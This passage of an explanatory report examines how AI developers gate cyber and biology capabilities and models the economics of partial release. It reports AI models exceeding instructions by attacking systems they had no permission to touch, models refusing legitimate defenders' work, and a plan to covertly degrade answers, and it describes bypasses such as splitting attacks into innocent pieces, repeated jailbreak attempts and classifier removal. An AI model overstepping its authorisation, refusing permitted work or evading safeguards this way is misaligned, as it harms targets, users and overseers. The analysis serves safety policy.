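Later in August, Anthropic tried another kind of gate, in which customers receive the model's results but can't give it instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. A person must approve every fix. Customers can't ask Mythos 5 to turn a flaw into an attack, because they never write to it. Anthropic was also helping security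 companies build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle.

This let Anthropic offer some of the model's most sensitive abilities to any business on its Enterprise plan. But the protection depends on customers scanning only their own code. A description of an unpatched flaw in widely used open-source software would also help an attacker, even if it didn't include a working attack.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September, again identical apart from their safeguards. Liu notes in the blog post *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that vetted individuals as well as organisations could apply for access, through one programme for cybersecurity and another for life sciences. When Anthropic expanded the cybersecurity programme in October, it included Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 at every level as well as Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocking classifiers. Fable 5.2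 and Mythos 5.2 kept the same division in November.

Vetting users before they reach the model matters partly because models are poor at doing it themselves. Anyone can claim to own the server they want to attack. Anthropic found in testing that Mythos 5.1 accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A company that has already checked an account can rely less on the model's judgement of such claims.

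### OpenAI's permission levels

Trusted Access for Cyber is OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access offered in May 2026. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer blocks on work such as analysing malicious software and checking fixes. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems to test its defences.

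OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. The first was for code demonstrating a flaw that was already public. GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards refused or offered a safer alternative, while the version for approved defenders wrote the code. The second was to run that code against a live system. The version for approved defenders declined, and GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the task.

A person at the highest level could use the same wording to request help with testing their own company's server or breaking into somebody else's. OpenAI acknowledged that broader access would require more confidence about who was using the model, which systems they were targeting and whether the work was authorised. An identity check establishes only who the user is.

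Even the middle level involved a yes-or-no decision, because OpenAI either approved a defender or didn't. OpenAI set out the conditions in its help pages. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI reviews each application and considers how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Signing a contract doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, and some safeguards remain after approval. Customers may not resell access or build it into products for others.

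OpenAI has since made the account rules stricter. From June 1 it required individuals using its most permissive models to have logins that resist phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had this protection. From September 1 every individual account in the programme needed a physical security key. These rules make it much harder for an outsider to use a stolen password, but they don't prevent misuse by an approved employee. OpenAI relies on monitoring and signed legal statements to address that risk.

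In August OpenAI reorganised the levels under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general-purpose model without the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak Red gives access to specialised cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many advanced requests, including getting around login systems and gaining greater privileges on a computer, each version completed in an internal test.

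| Version of the model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For these requests, Daybreak's three access levels worked like two. Removing the classifiers for Blue users barely changed the result, because Sol itself still refused nearly everything. Nearly all the extra permission came with the move to Red. The test leaves out ordinary defensive work, where Blue users probably gained much more. Still, it shows that access a company describes as graded can be close to all or nothing for the most dangerous tasks.

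OpenAI also relaxed the rule against passing on access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that companies including Accenture, IBM and Cisco could now build the models into their security products and use them in work for customers. A single approval could affect thousands of organisations that OpenAI hadn't vetted, so OpenAI had to trust the approved company to limit what its customers could do.

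By November, the specialised model was also more capable than the public one, at least in OpenAI's tests. GPT-5.5-Cyber had differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer requests. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a few Daybreak Red customers on November 5, beat GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. Irregular, the outside laboratory that tested Astra, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to build working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in Linux, the software that runs many of the world's servers.

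OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber at its Critical threshold and protected it more heavily than earlier versions. By default, requests sent by customers' software must come from networks OpenAI has approved, so stolen login details alone don't give access. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a product listing, adds that customers need approval for this model in addition to Daybreak Red access.

None of these checks would stop the model from exceeding a legitimate user's instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI tested for this by giving GPT-6 Cyber a difficult task with easily compromised services nearby that it had no permission to attack. The model attacked them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added its usual safety instructions, it saw no attacks. The improvement is large, but a customer's network won't resemble a test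 that OpenAI designed around one past incident.

Google has gone further in removing restrictions for approved users. Shao reports that Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without any cybersecurity guardrails. To prevent misuse, Google has to rely on its vetting and the programme's rules, because no classifier would block a harmful cybersecurity request.

### Accounts that get less

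Trusted access gives some users more than the public gets, and OpenAI also gives some users less. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made the model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considered higher risk. It also began including more context when monitoring high-risk users, which makes it easier to catch misuse that emerges over several conversations.

This is a sensible use of graded evidence. A few suspicious requests may not justify banning a user but may justify blocking some capabilities. If the suspicion is wrong, the user loses only some help with security work. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement what makes an account higher risk, how many accounts it had restricted or how a user could contest the decision. Without that information, an innocent security student would find it hard to tell a restricted account from an unusually cautious model.

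Account-level restrictions are also a second defence when refusals fail. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra didn't refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credited new training methods for the drop, so the result mainly reflects the model's own refusals rather than the classifiers around it. Because the test requests were designed to defeat refusals, the 8.5% isn't an estimate of how many real attacks would succeed.

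An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of avoiding a refusal, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. But repeated attempts can still raise the attacker's chance of success, so a company should react to a series of refused requests as well as refusing each one. By the tenth attempt, it has much better evidence about the user than at the first.

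### The same model with and without its safeguards

The layers of a gate can hide each other's failures. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a clear example. SecureBio, an independent group that evaluates biological risks from AI, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November before its public release. OpenAI supplied variants of the same checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model) with different safeguards switched on.

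One test measured whether the model would help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders.

| Safeguards | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Early variant, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| All three variants with production safeguards | 100% |
| No biology safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |

The early variant of the model itself refused almost nothing on this test, whereas earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio had tested in this way had refused every request. The production safeguards still blocked every request, so an ordinary customer would have seen no difference, and a test of the finished product alone would have missed the difference.

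The variant without safeguards scored 69.8% on the evasion test, so refusals were protecting against a real ability. SecureBio points out that jailbreaks can defeat classifiers and that developers switch classifiers off for trusted users. Someone with trusted access, or a thief using their account, might then have been using a model that rarely refused harmful requests.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and a week later OpenAI supplied updated variants, one of which refused every request with the classifiers off. The quick response is encouraging and shows why developers should give outside testers access to a model with some safeguards turned off. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had fixed the broader problem, because the change may have been narrow, and a perfect score on the test that prompted it can't rule that out.

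Counting refusals also misses some intermediate cases. Sometimes the early variant replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and helped with the rest of the task. SecureBio judged that this could reduce the direct risk, but that the user might apply the same help to a harmful sequence. A table of refusals counts such an answer as a failure, although it is less dangerous than full cooperation.

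### What rate limits can slow down

A rate limit caps the number of requests a user can make, whatever their content, so it can slow only misuse that needs many requests, such as attacks on thousands of targets, repeated jailbreak attempts or copying a model's abilities by distillation. It can't stop a user who needs only one answer, such as the missing step in a plan to make a weapon, because any limit that customers would accept allows at least one request.

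Suppose a competitor needs ten million answers to make a useful copy of a model. With a limit of 1,000 answers a day, one account would take more than 27 years to collect them, but a thousand accounts would take ten days. The limit works only if additional accounts are hard to get or the company can tell that the same people control them. Identity checks and physical security keys strengthen a rate limit because each new account then needs another credible person to hold it.

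Prices are a weak substitute for rate limits. Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), so ten million 1,000-token answers would cost $500,000, plus the cost of the questions. That would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded AI company. This may be why Anthropic also uses a classifier to detect distillation. If it detects an attempt, the competitor receives answers from Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and copies that instead.

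Rate limits can also give the company time to notice an attack. The maximum number of requests an attacker can make before the company responds is roughly the daily limit per account, multiplied by the number of accounts and the number of days until detection. With a limit of 200 requests a day, 50 accounts and three days to detection, that is 30,000 requests. Halving the detection time would reduce the total as much as halving the limit, and legitimate customers would prefer it.

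Companies also need to choose what to count. A cap on messages would count a chatbot request that produces a paragraph the same as an agent request that starts a day of work using dozens of helper agents, as in OpenAI's trials of Astra. A cap on computing time or tokens would better reflect how much the user can do, but it would also restrict a defender scanning a large body of code, whose volume of use may be similar to an attacker's.

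A company could avoid some of this drawback by limiting only how many blocked requests each user can make. Most people would never notice the limit, and it would make repeated jailbreak attempts much slower. But it would penalize the security workers and biologists whose legitimate requests the classifiers most often block by mistake.

The published case for rate limits as a safeguard is much weaker than the case for classifiers, at least in the main announcements about these models. Neither Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 nor OpenAI's announcements about Daybreak and Astra specify a usage cap chosen for safety or report how much misuse one prevented. Anthropic's announced limits were due to computing capacity. It planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge for it separately until it had enough computing power to include it again. Such limits may reduce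 misuse by accident, but a company will raise them when it gets more chips, whether or not the model has become safer.

### Data retention as a condition of access

Some misuse becomes visible only when a company compares many requests. In the tests of Fable 5.1 described earlier, for example, testers split an attack into innocent-looking pieces. A classifier that checks only one piece may not detect anything to block. A person who can see a month of requests has a better chance of spotting the attack, but only if the company has kept them.

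Anthropic therefore requires customers using Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability to let it store their data for 30 days. The rule covers everything customers send and receive, even through another company's service. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data, to log every time staff look at it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. The data also helps Anthropic find harmless requests that its classifiers blocked by mistake. OpenAI has a similar but looser rule for its trusted access programme, where approval doesn't by default entitle customers to have nothing stored.

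Stored data is a limited safeguard. An attacker who spreads the work over several months or several companies' models leaves only part of the evidence in any one place. Stored data also helps after the first harmful answer, so it is better suited to stopping a long campaign than to preventing a single disclosure.

The data-retention rule is hardest on customers with confidential information. Anthropic wrote in June that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers", but didn't quantify them. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says its staff were careful about what they used Fable 5 for because the model's provider was keeping their history. A hospital or law firm might be unable to use the model at all, however trustworthy it is, because it has promised its patients or clients that no outsider will store their data.

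### The cost to legitimate researchers

Gates most hinder people whose normal work resembles an attack. In August Axios reported that frontier models were refusing many cyber defenders' requests at high rates. Security researchers had told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber persistently refused them, even though OpenAI had approved them for its most permissive level. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company, said that the model's successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish that comment, so it is evidence of the best cases and not of the average.

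Legitimate users can lose time even when they aren't working on security. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might slow, pause or stop unrelated tasks, especially long-running agent tasks. People using ChatGPT or Codex might be able to review the action and continue, but a task started through the API would stop, which could waste a night's work if nobody was watching.

How bad these losses look depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it would have held Fable 5 back until its safeguards were precise, a biologist lost nothing from the June launch, since the gate sent most biology questions to Opus 4.8, which they could already use. Everyone else got a better model sooner. If Anthropic would have released the model without classifiers, the same biologist lost access to its strongest abilities for two months, and perhaps a promising line of research. The first comparison is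 fairer, because Anthropic had said in April that it wouldn't offer models of this class widely without such safeguards.

That argument supports a temporary gate better than a permanent one. Penn told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer harmless requests to trigger the fallback as testing continued. The August biology update suggests that Anthropic meant it. But a company notices successful attacks and rarely hears about experiments that people abandoned because a request was blocked. Unless it measures mistaken blocks and publishes the results, it will probably keep a gate too strict for too long.

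Verification reduces the burden on users who can get it. Individuals can apply to both companies, and Liu had enrolled in OpenAI's programme before applying to Anthropic's. Applicants still have to wait for a decision, and OpenAI may require details about their organisation and planned work. This is easy for a bank's security team but harder for a student new to the subject.

Researchers who hit a visible block at least know that they need another tool. Anthropic, however, initially planned to quietly make Fable 5's answers worse when requests seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, as it disclosed in the safety report published with the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an immediate outcry. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, called it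 "shockingly hostile". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also criticised the plan. It was much more accepting of the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, though it found them quite sensitive and potentially frustrating.

The critics had a good case. A researcher who gets a refusal can ask someone else, but one who unknowingly gets a degraded answer may build on it, or conclude that an idea doesn't work when it does. The researcher's published results could then be wrong, and nobody checking them would know why. Secrecy does help against a competitor trying to copy the model, who would otherwise learn which requests trigger the safeguard.

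Anthropic dropped the hidden version within two days. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the company acknowledged that it had made the "wrong tradeoff" and began openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8, with a reason that customers' software could read. Anthropic left the classifier's cut-off unchanged, so the same requests still triggered it.

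## How much access a given level of confidence justifies

A developer can use gates, limits and stages to set a model's exposure almost anywhere between no use and unlimited use. The right level depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and on how harm grows with use. In some cases the best choice is still either no use or unlimited use.

A simple calculation shows why. Let e be exposure, from 0 (nobody has access) to 1 (full release), and let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Full release brings a net benefit B if the model is safe and causes a net harm H, in the same units, if it is dangerous. Suppose the developer wants the highest expected value, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

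### When harm grows in proportion to use

Suppose that doubling exposure doubles both the benefit and the harm. Online fraud may work roughly like this, since twice as many users will include about twice as many fraudsters. The expected value of a release is then

e × [(1 − p)B − pH]

The part in square brackets doesn't depend on e. If it is positive, every increase in exposure helps, so full release is best. If it is negative, every increase hurts, so no release is best. It changes sign at

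p = B/(B + H)

With B = 1 and H = 9, the cut-off is 10%. A developer should release the model to everyone if it puts the probability of danger at 9%, and to nobody if it puts it at 11%. No current test could reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

A mistake near the cut-off does little damage, even though the jump there looks arbitrary. Full release has an expected value of 0.10 at 9% and −0.10 at 11%, compared with a possible benefit of 1. Mistakes far from the cut-off are much more serious. At 30%, full release has an expected loss of 2. If harm does grow in proportion to use, a developer that reduces its evidence to a yes or no discards no information it could have used. This is the best theoretical defence of a binary release decision.

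The cut-off also depends heavily on H. If H is 99 instead of 9, the cut-off falls from 10% to 1%. Two people who agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous can therefore reach opposite decisions if they disagree about how bad the danger would be.

The same formula can justify partial release when users differ. Suppose that B = 1 whether a model goes to vetted security teams or to the public, but H = 1 for the security teams, who are unlikely to misuse it, and H = 9 for the public. The cut-off is then 50% for the security teams and 10% for the public, so at p = 20% only the security teams should get the model. Anthropic's split between Mythos and Fable follows this pattern. Each group gets a yes or no for each kind of task, and total exposure falls between full release and none.

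### When harm grows faster than use

Harm can also grow faster than use if the people who contain it have limited capacity. A team that can repair ten software flaws a week will keep up with a few attackers, but a hundred flaws a week will leave most of them open. Suppose that harm grows with the square of exposure, so that doubling exposure quadruples the harm. The expected value becomes

(1 − p)Be − pHe²

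The first users now add much more benefit than harm, and each later user adds more harm than the one before. The developer should widen access until the next user's expected harm equals their expected benefit, which happens at

e = (1 − p)B/(2pH)

If the formula gives more than 1, full release is best. The table compares the two cases, again with B = 1 and H = 9.

| Probability of danger | Best exposure if harm is proportional to use | Best exposure if harm grows with the square of use |
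|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 9% | 1 | 0.56 |
| 10% | Any level is equally good | 0.50 |
| 11% | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.06 |

Here a yes-or-no decision does waste evidence. At p = 10%, releasing to half the possible users is worth about 0.23, while full release and no release are both worth nothing. Small errors in p also matter less to users when access varies with p, because moving from 9% to 11% reduces exposure by about a fifth instead of ending it.

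In the last row, the formula allows some exposure even though the model is as likely to be dangerous as not, because squaring a small number makes it tiny. This would be badly wrong for a danger that a handful of people could cause.

### When one malicious user is enough

Some harms take only one person to cause. If a model could guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, the second and third malicious users might add little to the damage the first had already done. The risk then depends mainly on the chance that the users include at least one such person.

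Suppose each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the harm, independently of the others. With n users, the chance that at least one causes it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. That is about 9.5% with 1,000 users, 63% with 10,000 and over 99.99% with 100,000. The risk rises steeply at first and then flattens, because more users add little once the harm is almost certain. The chance of a leak from Project Glasswing's partners, calculated earlier, follows the same curve.

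Partial release can then be the worst option. Take a possible audience of 100,000 people, with B = 1, H = 9 and p = 5%. Releasing the model to 10,000 of them brings a tenth of the benefit of full release but 63% of the expected harm, for a net loss of about 0.19. Withholding the model has a net value of zero, and full release has a net value of about 0.50. The loss is greatest at around 16,000 users, and release becomes better than withholding only above about 47,000.

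This argument doesn't justify giving everyone a model that could help kill millions of people. H would then be enormous compared with B, and the best choice would be no release unless p were tiny. The calculation also shows that a small trial isn't necessarily safe. A developer can lower the risk much more by vetting users. If vetting reduces the share of malicious users from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the risk with 1,000 users falls from 9.5% to 0.1%.

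Most AI models have abilities that fit each of these cases. A single level of access for the whole model will therefore be too strict for some abilities or too loose for others. A developer might reasonably offer writing help to everyone, expand cybersecurity help gradually as defenders catch up, and limit the most dangerous biology help to a few vetted specialists.

### Choosing a share without knowing the odds

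All these calculations need a value for p, which developers often have no good way to estimate. The economist Charles Manski worked out how to choose a level of access without knowing p. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007), he proposed replacing the yes-or-no approval of new drugs in the United States with a process that would vary a drug's permitted use as evidence accumulated.

Manski uses a criterion called minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951. Regret is the difference between the best result a decision-maker could have achieved with full knowledge and the result they got. The minimax-regret choice is the one whose largest possible regret is smallest.

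To apply this to an AI model, suppose that withholding it has a value of 0 and that full release would have a net effect somewhere between L, which is below 0, and U, which is above 0. The developer releases the model to a share s of possible users. If the effect turns out to be U, the developer regrets leaving some people out, and its regret is U(1 − s). If the effect turns out to be L, it regrets letting some people in, and its regret is −Ls. Raising s reduces the first of these amounts and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That gives

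s = U/(U − L)

If the net benefit of full release could be anywhere from −3 to 1, the developer minimizes its maximum regret by releasing the model to 25% of users. Its regret then can't exceed 0.75, compared with a possible 3 for full release and 1 for no release. If better safeguards improve the worst case to −0.5, the share rises to 67%. The developer can therefore expand access as its confidence grows without estimating a probability.

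If U is B and L is −H, this formula gives a share of B/(B + H), which is also the cut-off for proportional harm. With B = 1 and H = 9, a developer that trusts its estimate of p releases to everyone if p is below 10% and to nobody if p is above 10%, while a developer with no estimate releases to 10% of users.

Manski gives the example of an imaginary disease, x-pox, with two possible treatments. One saves everybody who takes it and the other saves nobody, but doctors don't know which is which. Under minimax regret, they give each treatment to half the population, so half survive for certain. To maximise the expected number of survivors, they would instead give everyone the treatment that seems more likely to work, even if that leaves a 49% chance that everyone dies.

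A planner who uses probabilities might also split the population between treatments if losing everyone would be more than twice as bad as losing half. Manski shows that if welfare rises with the logarithm of the survival rate, the planner should give each treatment to a share of the population equal to its probability of working. Partial release can therefore follow from a strong dislike of very large losses, even when the decision maker uses probabilities.

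Another well-known rule, maximin, chooses the option with the best worst case. It would never release an AI model while L was below 0, however small the possible harm or large the possible benefit. Admissibility is a weak test for eliminating bad rules. A rule fails it if another rule would improve expected welfare across all the possible situations. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that when data leave the effect of a treatment partly unknown, every rule passes this test, "no matter how exotic". The choice between minimax regret and expected value is therefore partly a judgement about which mistakes are worse.

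Manski intends the share to change over time. In one example, patients on the standard treatment live an average of 3.5 of the next five years. Nothing is known about the new drug, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5 years, and the formula gives it to 30% of patients. In the following years the share goes to 28%, 35%, 50%, 98% and finally 100%. The share falls slightly after the first year, even though fewer patients die on the new drug than on the old one, because the deaths rule out the most optimistic possibilities. A developer using this method should expect some reassuring results to reduce access for a while.

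The blog Healthcare Economist objected to partial approval of drugs. If a drug is beneficial, it will be hard to justify limiting its sale, and if it may be harmful, "why sell it at all"? This objection is strongest when the regulator already knows whether the drug is beneficial or harmful. Otherwise, the regulator risks either approving a harmful drug or withholding a beneficial one, and partial approval limits the damage from either mistake. But patients denied a drug that turns out to work are still harmed, and they may not accept that minimising the regulator's maximum regret justifies this.

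The formula is harder to apply to AI because Manski assumes that the total effect is proportional to the number of people treated. That is reasonable for a heart drug, since one patient's pill doesn't harm another patient, but an AI model's users can harm people who never use it. If the range is again −3 to 1, the possible audience is 100,000, and one user in 10,000 would cause all the harm alone, the minimax-regret share falls from 25% to about 4%. The largest possible regret is then 0.96, only slightly less than the 1 from releasing nothing.

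The formula is also very sensitive to the worst case. If U is 1, the share is 1% when L is −99 and 0.1% when L is −999. As L approaches the scale of human extinction, the share approaches zero, whatever the evidence about the odds. Manski allows a planner to leave out outcomes it considers infeasible, but deciding whether to leave one out is itself a yes-or-no judgement, and it largely determines the share. A developer that includes a catastrophe worth −999 releases the model to one user in a thousand, but if it decides that the catastrophe can't happen and the worst case is −0.5, it releases the model to two-thirds of users.

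Manski also admits that applying the rule afresh to each group of patients may not be best over many years. The rule is designed to do as well as possible for the current group only. Giving the treatment to any of them produces some evidence that might help later patients, but the formula doesn't take the value of that evidence into account.

### The value of waiting

The economics paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes the value of waiting for more evidence before building on wild land. Building is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the untouched land will turn out to be. If people will learn more about its value, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, because they can still build on it later.

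*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restates the argument with two periods. It defines option value as the difference between the value of preserving the land today if better information will arrive and its value if none will. Option value is never negative, since the owner can always ignore the information. It also doesn't depend on the owner being risk-averse.

Their partly hypothetical example is a mountain tract in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. Breeders might use the plant to create a perennial crop. The expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from developing the tract and $0.763 billion from preserving it. Preservation still has an option value of $0.328 billion because the plant might prove extremely valuable. Development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

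Publishing a model's weights is a close parallel. Suppose B = 1, H = 9 and p = 5%, and a developer could learn for certain whether the model is dangerous by waiting for a tenth of its useful life. The developer would lose a tenth of the benefit by waiting.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0.50 |
| Wait, learn nothing and then publish | 0.45 |
| Wait, learn the truth and publish only if the model is safe | 0.855 |
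| Host the model now, learn the truth and withdraw it if it is dangerous | 0.905 |

The option value is 0.405, the difference between waiting with and without learning. A delay that produces no evidence is just a cost.

Hosting the model does best here because the developer gets some benefit while waiting and can still stop most of the harm. This result depends on two generous assumptions, that harm is proportional to use and that withdrawing the model ends the harm. If one malicious user could cause all the harm in the first week, withdrawing the model later would prevent much less of it.

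Fisher and Hanemann assume that benefits are proportional to development, so the landowner should develop either all of the tract or none of it. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann notes that some conclusions need modifying if partial development is possible. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that learning doesn't depend on development, because botanists can study a wild plant without anyone developing its habitat. It is less clear whether people can study the dangers of AI without releasing it, and economists who model AI adoption disagree.

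### Whether time or use provides the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. They assume the damage is proportional to the technology's quality, reasoning that a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. People learn about the risk only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

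Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming. Each sector still faces a yes-or-no choice at any given moment, but adoption across the economy is gradual because different sectors adopt the technology at different times.

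In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce that chance to about 8%. Half the sectors that had adopted the technology couldn't switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

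When the possible damage from a technology exceeds its benefits, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because faster growth also makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller fraction of the total. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth favours faster adoption. The 40 and 60 years are a poor guide to how long an AI company should wait, because they also depend on the assumed 20-year average, which determines how reassuring each year without a disaster is.

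Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology. The more they use it in the first of two periods, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with "lab learning", which requires no adoption.

If adoption is reversible, a bold release is more attractive because people can learn from it. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, with probability p, is harmful and also does damage of 10, for a net harm of 9. Let the second period count for 0.9 as much as the first. Full adoption is worth 1 − 10p in the first period and reveals whether the technology is harmful. In the second period people keep it only if it is safe, which adds 0.9(1 − p). The total is positive as long as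 p is below about 17%, compared with 10% without learning. Learning therefore raises the acceptable risk, but the best choice is still either full adoption or none.

If adoption is irreversible, partial release can be best. With the same numbers, full adoption is best only if the probability of harm is below about 5.5%, and zero adoption is best if it is above about 12%. At 10%, the best exposure is half the economy. Wider use makes people more likely to discover the harm, but leaves less of the economy for that discovery to protect. The value of the discovery is therefore proportional to e(1 − e), where e is the share of the economy exposed, and is greatest when e is one half.

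Gans compares how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption in each situation. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology even if they expected to learn nothing, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| | People learn by using the technology | People learn in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Adopt faster | No change |
| Adoption is irreversible | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

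Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that early adoption in a few sectors might also help people learn. Gans thinks laboratory evidence is most useful where the laboratory resembles the real world, as with physical products, and less useful where results depend on how people change their behaviour.

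Testing can reveal some of frontier AI's dangers before release. SecureBio could find a weakness in a model's biology refusals before launch, and OpenAI could test Astra on a browser without releasing it. One malicious user may be enough to cause harm of these kinds, so the case for waiting is strong. Developers learn much more from use about which legitimate requests their classifiers block, or how millions of people respond to a chatbot's advice. Those problems are usually reversible for a hosted model, which favours a faster release.

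### Capping a developer that knows more than its regulator

In these models, the person choosing the level of adoption wants what is best for society. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider private firms, which adopt too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage they cause. Firms may even adopt in the wrong order, since a use that harms democracy can be profitable for a social media company. The right tax in each sector would correct this, but the government would have to know how much damage to expect there. A simpler policy, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and makes the others wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is always better than leaving the choice to firms.

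*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a harder case for the regulator. The developer learns privately as it scales up its technology and wants to go further than society would. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the policy with the best worst-case result combines a fixed fee with a hard limit. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for going further.

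The policy works because bad news from the developer is more trustworthy than good news. The developer is more eager to continue than the regulator, so evidence bad enough to make it stop would make the regulator want to stop too. A tax on each step could distort that choice. When the news is good, however, the developer may be just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. A long period without a disaster can produce this weak optimism. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, the result for society can be arbitrarily bad. This conflicts with Acemoglu and Lensman's result, in which taxes work well because everyone in the model has the same information.

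The limit is binary for a developer that reaches it, but a regulator that is also learning should raise or lower the limit as its own confidence changes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from scaling up and from waiting, since some side effects appear only after enough time has passed. In that model, the best worst-case policy is a speed limit, which caps how far the technology can scale up by each date and changes with new information. Going slower than the cap has option value, because the developer can still avoid an irreversible step if new evidence is unfavorable.

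Among the policies that do best in the worst case, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This is useful when companies and governments revise their rules as often as they have in 2026.

But the regulator has to set the cap using its own knowledge, and the proof guarantees only that it will do at least as well as if it had controlled the technology itself. A regulator that knows little may set the cap far too high or too low. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

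A developer might, for example, promise to expand its user base no more than tenfold at each stage. It would need four steps to get from 10,000 users to 100 million, and it could stop at any of them. Anthropic took one much larger step when it opened Fable 5 to the public. Smaller steps would give a developer more chances to catch harms that grow with use. They would do much less against a danger that requires only one malicious user. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, there is a 63% chance that the first 10,000 users already include at least one.

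## What a limited stage can and cannot reveal

A developer can match access to its confidence in a model only if each stage of the release changes that confidence. If a preview would have turned up no problems whether or not the model was dangerous, finding none is no reason to let more people in. Some faults show up within days of limited use, while others could stay hidden through months of it.

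### How much a quiet preview rules out

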